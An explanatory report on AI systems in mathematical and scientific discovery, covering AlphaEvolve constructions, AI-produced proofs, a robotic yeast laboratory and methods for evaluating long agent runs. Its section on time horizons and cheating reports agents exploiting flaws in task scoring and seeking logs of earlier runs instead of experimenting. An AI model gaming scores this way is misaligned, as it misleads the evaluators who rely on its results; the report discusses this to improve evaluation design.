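In early 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues began trying AlphaEvolve on a new problem every day or two. Most of the problems were to find an object that is as large, small or dense as possible, so a computer could score each attempt quickly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 of the 67 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. In some of the 36, the known solution was already the best possible.

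These results came from repeated experiments. In AlphaEvolve's standard mode, the language model wrote search programs instead of proposing objects directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to the language model could trigger millions of quick tests.

### How large were the gains?

One of the problems concerns finite-field Kakeya sets. In three dimensions, these are sets of points in a grid of p³ points, where p is a prime number and the coordinates wrap around at the edges. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. An earlier construction used ¼p³ + ⅞p² points, plus an error term proportional to p. For about half of all primes, AlphaEvolve found one with ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points, which improves only the error term. When p is 101, the new set has 266,501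 of the grid's 1,030,301 points. If the old error term was about p, that is roughly 100 fewer points than before, or 0.04% of the set.

A small hint made a large difference on a related problem, about Nikodym sets. In a plane with q² points, where q is a perfect square, experts already knew how to build a Nikodym set that leaves out about q^(3/2) points. The sets from AlphaEvolve's first runs left out only an amount proportional to q·log q, which grows much more slowly. After the team told it what size was possible, AlphaEvolve quickly found much better sets and eventually matched the experts. The hint contained no method, so AlphaEvolve had been capable of finding much better sets than its first runs produced.

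Tao and his colleagues conclude in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to look for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that require deep new insights. By that assessment, mathematicians could have found most of the 23 improvements with existing methods.

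### The Bruhat intervals

AlphaEvolve did something more surprising in an area of mathematics that fewer people study. In the *Bruhat order* on arrangements of n cards, one arrangement lies above another if you can reach it from the other by swapping pairs of cards, with every swap making the cards less sorted. All the arrangements between two given ones form a Bruhat interval. The d-invariant is a number that roughly measures how complex the interval is, and a computer can calculate it quickly.

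*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the largest possible d-invariant. The researchers' own best construction gave 2n − 4 for even n. They first tried FunSearch, which cost about $10 and reached 2n − 5 after they adjusted one number in its program by hand. They then gave AlphaEvolve a prompt that stated the known bound and asked for a general construction. The evaluator averaged the d-invariant over every n from 10 to 50.

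For several hours the results still grew roughly like 2n. After running overnight, AlphaEvolve had a program whose results grew faster. When n is a power of two, the program gives ½ · n · log₂ n:

| Number of cards | People's construction | AlphaEvolve's construction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 64 | 124 | 192 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

The run tested between 3,000 and 5,000 programs, and its language-model use would have cost about $70 at public prices.

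The winning program was long, and much of its code did nothing useful. Ellenberg noticed that it became very short when n was a power of two. With eight cards numbered 0 to 7, reversing the three binary digits of each number turns 1 (001) into 4 (100), and the sorted list into 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The second arrangement is the same list backwards.

The mathematicians then recognised that the interval between these two arrangements is a hypercube, a cube in many dimensions. For eight cards, each arrangement in the interval corresponds to one set of answers to 12 yes-or-no questions, so the interval contains 2¹² = 4,096 arrangements. They proved that the pattern holds whenever the number of cards is a power of two, and *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) later gave a second proof.

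People chose the question and interpreted the answer, while AlphaEvolve chose what to test. Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't asked for big hypercubes, and the prompt contained no such request. But a 2002 thesis had already raised the question of how large such hypercubes could be, and Ellenberg and colleagues had suspected that they were connected to large d-invariants.

The idea was also closer to known work than it first appears. Specialists in numerical integration already used the same permutations. The mathematicians had found the pair for eight cards, but at that size the pair is no better than their own construction, and they hadn't noticed the binary pattern.

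AlphaEvolve also nearly lost the idea of reversing the digits. Some earlier programs in the run had done this, but they did badly when n wasn't a power of two. The only powers of two between 10 and 50 are 16 and 32, so their average scores were poor, and the final program doesn't descend from them. AlphaEvolve later found the same rule in a program that worked for every n. A different scoring method would have saved the early programs. The largest possible d-invariant never falls as n grows, so the evaluator could have credited a program at each n with its best result for any n up to that one.

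Ellenberg and colleagues describe one successful overnight run. We don't know how often repeat runs would succeed, or whether thousands of independent attempts would have found the same rule.

### From constructions to proofs

Much of mathematics requires proofs rather than objects that can be scored. Partial proofs are hard to score, since one wrong step can make everything after it worthless. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, got around this by checking ChatGPT's proofs himself. He wanted to show that a well-known 1983 method for finding the lowest point of a function always converges. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but he picked out the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. He had a proof of a simpler version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

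Eleven months later, OpenAI announced a proof from a far larger search. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to anyone who can settle whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blowup, and the question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The prize rules allow such a force, although *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that most people understand the problem as the version without one.

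OpenAI's staff chose the problem. After hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions. They asked some groups of agents to prove that blowups never happen and others to prove that blowups can happen. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

About 100 agents solved one of the easier questions, blowup in the Euler equations for a fluid without friction, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to collect each group's most useful findings for new prompts. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. This method combines findings from its branches, while fork-and-flush discards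 all but one branch.

The result is a conventional analytical proof, so it probably came mainly from long reasoning divided among many agents rather than from an experiment loop. OpenAI doesn't report how much code execution contributed. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean check either accepts a complete proof or rejects it, much like the five-change problem, where the score improves only at the end. The Euler solution and the groups' partial results gave the agents something to build on before they had a complete proof.

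The number of failed attempts is hard to work out. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The announcement mentions only one other success, the Euler proof. Staff took agents off the remaining problems partway through, so the lack of other proofs doesn't mean those problems were too hard. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

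### How much was already known?

The proof relied on a strategy that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow, and combined them into a flow that blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but combining the layers could make the total force irregular, which the prize rules don't allow. The remaining problem was to keep the total force smooth.

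Experts thought a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was near. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working in the same direction with several AI models, including OpenAI's. They released proofs for related equations about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's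 prompts. The rumour that started OpenAI's project turned out to be about the pair, so their progress affected at least OpenAI's choice of problem.

### What have outside experts confirmed?

After a successful Lean check, people still have to confirm that the code states the right problem and, if there is also a written proof, that the proof matches the code.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result often sets stronger conditions than the corresponding steps of OpenAI's paper. The code therefore can't guarantee that the paper is correct. Hansen still thinks that the code proves the result, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI's explanation for the mismatch is that its models may have found two different proofs.

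Several larger claims followed. The table draws on that article and two later reports, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. It shows the status of the claims in late November 2026 unless it gives another date.

| Claim | Announced | Outside check | Written proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | OpenAI, 8 September | Clay Institute calls it "apparently" settled; review continues | 166 pages, public |
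| Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions | OpenAI, 26 October | Experts still studying it in late October | Public |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, 26 October | Experts still studying it in late October | Public |
| Yang–Mills theory has a sound mathematical basis | OpenAI, 26 October | Committee of five physicists satisfied on 10 November | 1,147 pages, not released |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | Two Lean organisations certified it on 21 November | Over 250,000 pages, not released |
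| Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November | Impossible until they release a missing data file | 79 pages, public |

The Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are spread out, is the most famous of these problems and has the strongest certificate. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its library of mathematics, checked both the statement and the proof. The proof is 17 million lines of code.

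Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, in his words, and supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports his warning that his own summary of Claude's part might make no sense. So although computers have checked the result, no person has yet fully interpreted it.

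The Yang–Mills proof also extends earlier work. Physicists already rely on Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, and the proof uses techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. He thinks the other half of the Millennium problem, the mass gap, is still far off because there is no similar work to start from.

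In these cases people supplied or chose the general approach, and AI systems took it much further than people had. That could still have required many original ideas, but it's hard to judge how much a proof departs from known work when nobody has read all of it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who worked with Tao on the 67 problems, told NPR that the first Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much" in its current form.

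The claim about the Exponential Time Hypothesis differs because it contradicts what researchers had long assumed about how fast algorithms can be. The models in Bao and colleagues' study seemed reluctant to contradict such assumptions, but a research team can assign agents to both sides of a question, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.

### How many failures lie behind the successes?

Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures". His own team did publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve fell short.

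A success rate can't be calculated from a list of successes alone. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's Astra model with ten results on longstanding problems, including three questions posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in the FrontierMath Erdős set, from the research organisation Epoch AI, in a run with a fixed budget. These reports can both be accurate if a developer reports its best results from many attempts.

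In October 2026 OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The number of manuscripts doesn't show how many problems the model attempted.

A challenge called First Proof fixed its questions in advance. In February 2026, mathematicians published ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data and gave entrants a week to solve them. AI models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. This high rate combines the successes of many entrants, much as best-of-N combines those of many runs.

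### A yeast laboratory

AlphaEvolve has also done well on problems outside mathematics where a computer can score the solutions. Google DeepMind reports that it raised a neural network's rate of finding workable solutions to power-grid problems from 14% to over 88%, and that it designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. Both figures are the company's own and come from a collection of successes.

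A biologist can't test thousands of candidates overnight in this way, because each test uses materials and takes as long as the cells need to grow. A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden therefore does much of its search before it reaches the laboratory. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes how it works with brewer's yeast:

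1. The researchers collected about 60,000 known relationships about yeast in a form that software can search.
2. A program that looks for logical rules found 735 patterns in them.
3. Combining these patterns with measurements of the chemicals in yeast cells gave 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids.
4. The researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids to test.
5. A language model designed the experiments and wrote instructions for the laboratory robots.
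6. The robots grew the yeast, and instruments measured its growth and chemistry.

The language model therefore played a fairly small part in choosing the hypotheses. Most of the 1,933 are still untested, so the number is a better measure of how many candidates the software can produce than of how many are true.

Some of the tested predictions failed. The system had predicted that arginine would protect yeast from lithium, but it didn't. Other experiments revealed unexpected interactions. For example, caffeine slows yeast growth, and adding arginine slowed it more than their separate effects would suggest.

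The system predicted that glutamate would help yeast survive formic acid, but an experiment didn't support the predicted mechanism. The researchers fed the new chemical measurements back into the software, where a statistical model ranked other compounds that might explain resistance. The ranking pointed to aminoadipate, which yeast makes while producing lysine, and this led to the main discovery. In a new experiment, growth in formic acid improved by about 7% for each additional millimole of aminoadipate per litre.

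This is a clear example of an experiment loop revising its hypothesis after a failure. The second experiment matters because a model that ranks many compounds will always put one at the top, even if none of them has any effect. The researchers say this is the first demonstration that aminoadipate can protect yeast from formic acid. The finding is new to the literature but close to existing knowledge, since both substances were familiar and the software was already looking for links of this kind.

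People set the scientific scope and safety limits, moved sample plates between machines and restocked supplies. The software proposed the hypotheses, helped design the tests and analysed the measurements, and the researchers judged what the results meant for biology. The study's senior author, Ross King, who also worked on the robot Adam, says people are still essential for setting research priorities.

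The system also stores its failed predictions and can check new hypotheses against them. For example, it proposed that proline would protect yeast from formic acid, but its database already held contradictory measurements from an earlier experiment that used proline as a control. The system therefore gave the hypothesis a low priority and avoided another laboratory run.

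## How can an evaluation measure long exploration?

The yeast system's work on formic acid and AlphaEvolve's overnight discovery each come from a single successful project. Measuring how often such a system succeeds requires a controlled test, which is expensive when runs are long.

### How many runs are enough?

On Cai and colleagues' grid-route task, single runs averaged 84.3 with a standard deviation of 13.3, and fork-and-flush averaged 92.8 with a standard deviation of 3.4. The 8.5-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of single runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, an evaluator who tried each method once would see the weaker one score higher about 27% of the time.

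The number of runs needed for each method is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ₁² + σ₂²) / δ²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations and δ is the difference in means. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the methods are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. Here n = 7.84 × (176.9 + 11.6) / 72.25, or about 20.5, so the evaluator needs 21 runs of each method. With three runs of each, the chance of detecting the difference is below one in five. The formula is only a guide, because runs that settle in different idea basins may produce clusters of scores instead of a bell curve.

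Forty-two short programming runs are affordable. Kirgis and colleagues, however, allowed six days and $3,000 of model credit per run. At those limits, 42 runs would cost up to $126,000, not counting graphics processors, and would take 252 days one after another. Experts would then need days to review each of the 42 papers. For a project like Safdar and Saadeldin's, 42 runs would use about 100,000 hours of graphics-processor time and take eight years if run in sequence. Detecting a difference half as large would quadruple all these figures.

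An evaluator can need fewer runs in total by doing more single runs than fork-and-flush runs, because single runs vary more. Twenty-four single runs and seven fork-and-flush runs give about the same statistical power as 21 of each, which reduces the total from 42 to 31, though the evaluator would need a pilot study to estimate the standard deviations. Another way to reduce the number of runs is to start both methods from the same half-finished program, as Li and colleagues did when they tested memory. This removes differences caused by early luck, but the evaluator can't tell from it which method makes a better start.

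### Plotting the score against the budget

A final score doesn't show whether an agent was still improving when its budget ran out. RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, compared agents with human experts at several time budgets on seven machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

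In RE-Bench, people gained more from extra time than AI agents did, but the 32-hour budget was a total across separate attempts. The benchmark compared people's and agents' best results from those attempts, so it didn't show what an agent could do with 32 uninterrupted hours. The agents it tested are also two years old, and newer ones can keep improving their results for days, as Claude Fable 5 did in the NanoGPT speedrun.

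METR has since proposed an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the version of the NanoGPT speedrun that minimises training time. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls this figure very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates.

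Six models then started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's human rate, $3,300 buys a speedup of about 1.3%, and beyond that point the money is better spent on a person. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

An evaluation's results depend heavily on the starting point. METR's agents had to improve a program that dozens of people had already optimised, while Prime Intellect's agents started far behind the human record. Using only one of these starting points would give a misleading estimate of how much progress agents can make.

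The graph should also include best-of-N and blind retrying as baselines, each with the same budget. Where the options are easy to list, a Bayesian optimisation baseline can show whether the language model improves on a standard statistical method.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research-funding agency ARIA, compares agents in a simulation where they mixed 40 compounds to make the best possible material and paid for every experiment. ARIA ran each setup 50 times, which is unusually many, and its staff also wrote an ordinary optimisation program for comparison. Letting agents write code, or keep notes on strategy between runs, helped surprisingly little. In some runs, the agent wrote a useful optimiser, while in others it spent most of the run debugging its code. If ARIA had run each setup only three times, it could easily have seen just one of these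 outcomes.

### Recording what the agent tried

An evaluation also needs to log every direction the agent considered, how much of the budget it spent there, why it stopped, and whether it returned. In the shadow evaluations, such records showed how early the agents had stopped exploring. The log should also include how strong each test was, since an agent may reject an idea after one noisy result without having ruled it out.

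Distance is harder to measure. Text embeddings are a poor guide, as Bao and colleagues' survey of scientists suggested, but evaluators who build their own task can set the distance themselves. They could hide a solution like the one in the five-change example, where the score improves only at the end, and vary the number of changes. With a 10% chance of proposing each change, a blind search would succeed this often in 1,000 trials:

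| Changes needed at once | Success rate of blind search |
|---|---|
| 2 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 1% |

An agent that still succeeded half the time at five changes would be doing something this blind search can't. The test would have to use unfamiliar components, because otherwise the agent might remember which changes belong together.

### What can each kind of test show?

| Type of evaluation | What it can show | What it can't show |
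|---|---|---|
| Scored benchmark | How results improve with budget, over many runs | Whether the agent can choose a worthwhile question |
| Simulation with a hidden truth | Whether the agent picked informative tests and found the right explanation | Whether it could cope with real laboratories and prior knowledge |
| Shadow evaluation | Whether experts on the same question value the work | A precise success rate, since each paper takes days to review |
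| Rediscovery test with a training cut-off | Whether the agent can reach an idea that later proved important | Whether it could find good ideas that people missed |

In a simulation, the evaluator knows exactly how the world works and can check every step, as Liu and colleagues did with causal relationships. ARIA also built five simulated worlds, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three. Those figures are the best of three runs, and ARIA didn't deduct points for wrong rules, so an agent could raise its score by guessing more.

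Simulations can't easily test distant ideas, though, because the designers have to think of every rule themselves. An evaluation could instead use past discoveries that surprised the experts of the time.

### Rediscovery tests

A rediscovery test gives an AI system what scientists knew before a discovery and checks whether it can make the discovery itself. A strict version would work like this:

1. The evaluators choose a historical discovery and train a model only on text from before it.
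2. They describe a problem that scientists faced then, without pointing to the facts that turned out to matter.
3. The model asks for experiments, and the evaluators supply the results of any that were possible at the time.
4. Experts compare its answer with the real discovery, and also accept an equivalent or better theory.

The description of a problem can give away much of the answer, so the same model could pass or fail a test depending on how the problem is described. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that theories of creativity based on finding patterns in data can't explain how Einstein discovered general relativity, his theory of gravity, because there was so little data. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* gives Zahavy's example of a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on a hidden planet.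 Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that it could come up with them. A prompt asking why people in free fall feel weightless would therefore be a large hint, while a prompt about Mercury alone might lead the model to propose another planet.

Suitable models are only starting to appear. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter in a 1935 patent or the computing machines in Alan Turing's 1936 paper. They report no attempts, and their model would probably struggle. Given examples of Python code, it can write only one-line programs or small variations on the examples. Poor scans of old books are one problem. With the same computing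 power, a model trained on ordinary machine-read scans performs only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions.

Text from after the cut-off also got into the training data, so the model has information about the United Nations and the post-war division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how surprising each event is to a model and asks the model questions about it. Models trained on historical text generally kept to their cut-offs, but the surprise measure alone can't rule out leaks. For now, a model might fail a rediscovery test only because it is weak, or pass because of a leak.

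### A test with current models

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents built on recent models the research question and experimental materials from each of three papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had no access to the papers' findings or the internet. Before the runs, the researchers divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 smaller discoveries. A language model then checked how many of these appeared in the agents' reports with supporting evidence, and blinded experts largely agreed with its grades.

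Du and Chung's system, Station, has six agents based on three models. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. A supervising agent makes them keep to their plans for a minimum period, and every 50 rounds they have to reconsider whether their work matters. The table shows the share of findings recovered, averaged over three runs. It gives a range for AI Scientist-v2 because the researchers tested that system with each of the three models.

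| Subject of the withheld paper | Station | Codex with several agents | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning inside a game-playing network | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% to 19.2% |
| Simple structure in language models' outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4% to 37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0% to 11.1% |

The planning paper appeared in 2025, so the models may have read it during training. Memory alone is unlikely to explain Station's result, since AI Scientist-v2 used the same models and recovered far less. But the question of how a network's plans guide its behaviour was also a hint, because it suggests that such plans exist and have an effect. Chung co-wrote the planning paper, so he knew the answer when he and Du set the task.

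When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the periodic reflection, Station's score on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. That is still about three times the best rival score, so most of Station's lead must come from something else, perhaps the mix of models or the shared papers. The systems had equal experiment time, but the researchers didn't equalize their model use. A best-of-N baseline with the same six agents working separately would help show whether collaboration mattered.

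The agents mostly missed the deeper findings. On the planning task, they could usually detect signals of the network's future moves but had trouble using those signals to change its plans. They also missed that the network plans both forwards and backwards. On the memory task, they were supposed to explain how networks forget, but they often worked on improving memory performance, which has a score. Du and Chung compare this to searching under a streetlight because the light is better there. A list of findings that build on one another is therefore a useful way to measure how far an agent gets.

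Counting only the original findings could penalise agents for good ideas of their own. To check this, one of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper. He gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mainly because they focused on minor details.

Du and Chung also set two questions that weren't based on a withheld paper. One was about *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a liking for cats, from another model's apparently unrelated data. The agents found that the trait passed on best when the trainable add-on to the model was medium-sized. Human researchers independently reported the same pattern after the agents' models had finished training, so the agents couldn't have memorised it. This is better evidence of discovery than the withheld papers provide, but Du and Chung ran each question only once and picked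 the interesting findings by hand.

### Hiding what the model already knows

Evaluators can also try to disguise a discovery. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) turns landmark results into puzzles without the usual technical terms. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why this might matter. A model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with the names replaced, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy on relativity stayed at 100% because it could still recognise the formula.

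Memory alone can't explain this drop. Two of the five cases were invented as controls, so the model couldn't have read about them, yet its accuracy on them also fell, from 83% to 25%. The names must have conveyed useful meaning as well as prompting recall, so disguising a problem can make it harder even for a system that has never seen the answer.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a result from a modern model, along with everything that would let it reconstruct the result from memory, and then asking the model to derive it again. A proof checker or hidden tests would mark the answer. This method would keep most of the model's ability, but it's hard to prove that the knowledge is gone, and removing too much could take away knowledge the derivation needs.

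A simpler approach is to block access to papers published after a certain date. *IdeaScientist* (2026) does this, and checked for leaks by asking each of five models about ten later papers. It found no reliable recall, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the models were unaware of every target paper. With a sample of only ten, a model that recognised none of them could plausibly still know up to a quarter of the full set.

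Testing systems on an unsolved problem avoids most of these difficulties. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends recording the question, the available information, the system's setup and any human help before anyone knows the result. First Proof, a mathematics challenge, fixed its questions in advance. But if every system fails, the evaluators don't know whether the problem was slightly too hard or completely out of reach.

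### Time horizons and cheating

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR tests a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time people need, h is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model can explore productively for 12 hours. It may finish such a task in minutes, or work for days on another without making progress.

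The estimate becomes unreliable when a model can solve nearly all the tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's was about 40, so much of that apparent progress was in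 the easy part of the scale.

METR's original tasks also left out much of what makes research difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between the tasks and real work, including that a program could score every task and that few tasks required careful use of a limited resource. An agent could therefore do well even if it wasted most of its experiments.

Cheating also adds uncertainty. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly in four runs, fails in three, and exploits a flaw in the scoring in the other three. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes. The same ten runs could therefore put the task above or below the 50% line. METR got three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored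 cheating.

Long runs give an agent more time to find such flaws. In ARIA's early tests, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. ARIA calls this sensible behaviour, since old logs are useful evidence, but it meant that repeated runs were no longer independent. An evaluator learns much less from fifty runs that share answers than from fifty separate ones. ARIA now isolates each run. Evaluators can also rescore the final solution on data the agent never had access to, and publish results with and without the suspicious runs.

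### Measuring research judgment

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures actual work instead of test tasks. It estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic reported that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. The share could also rise because staff assigned Claude more routine projects, even if Claude was no better at long exploration. To tell which had happened, outside reviewers would need to know what the projects were, how many failed and how often people stepped in.

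TastyBench tests the narrower skill of judging an idea before anyone tries it. Its developers ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gained citations, then had language models compare the papers' core ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly. When Gemini could read each paper's introduction and methods, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525, but those sections often discuss the results. Fashionable topics also attract more citations, and no people took the test for comparison. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can change its mind after a disappointing experiment, because the test covers only the initial choice of idea.

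METR has begun to include judgment in its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly where a program could check the answer, but were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful.

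## What does this imply for the pace of discovery?

Agents are improving fastest at work that a program can check. This could speed up research enormously if most discoveries come from searching for answers that a program can check, but it could change fairly little if researchers spend most of their time on other work.

### Is cheap parallel search enough?

With a verifier and enough money, a company can get fairly reliable results from an unreliable agent by running it many times. Suppose an agent solves a problem in only 5% of its runs, each run costs $100, and a verifier recognises a correct solution. For $6,000, the company can start 60 independent runs at once and have a 95% chance of at least one success in the time that one run takes.

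This calculation assumes that the agent has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each run. If it instead always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, its average success rate is still 5%, but 60 runs solve no more problems than one run does. Evaluators can distinguish these cases only by repeating runs on the same problems.

The verifier also has to be very accurate. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct solutions and 999 wrong ones, so an accepted solution has only about a 9% chance of being right. More attempts don't improve that ratio. Lean almost never accepts a false proof, which is a large part of why mathematics suits this approach.

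Without a verifier, people have to check the results. If an expert takes 40 hours to judge each result and charges $150 an hour, judging all 60 runs adds $360,000 to the $6,000 spent on the agents. Expensive laboratory tests also raise the total cost.

Parallel search also speeds up some problems more than others. In the earlier example of an idea that needs five changes, each with a 10% chance of being proposed, one agent needs about 50 trials when every change improves the score. A hundred agents that share their results would almost always find the next change in a single round and would finish in about five rounds. They would be only ten times as fast as one agent because each change builds on the last.

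When the score improves only after all five changes, the agents learn nothing from one another's failures, and a hundred agents are a hundred times as fast as one. But they still need about 1,000 rounds, which take more than three months if each experiment lasts two and a half hours.

If fast search is enough to make discoveries, the fields where computers can check answers quickly will gain first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, name software, games and mathematics. They also think breakthroughs in computational chemistry could lead to new materials while messier fields advance slowly. But a chemist would still have to make and test those materials, and faster search wouldn't shorten that step.

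### How much do the slow steps matter?

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 stay as they were. The project now takes 20.8 days, so it is about 4.8 times as fast. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the general formula:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets.

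| Share of the time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
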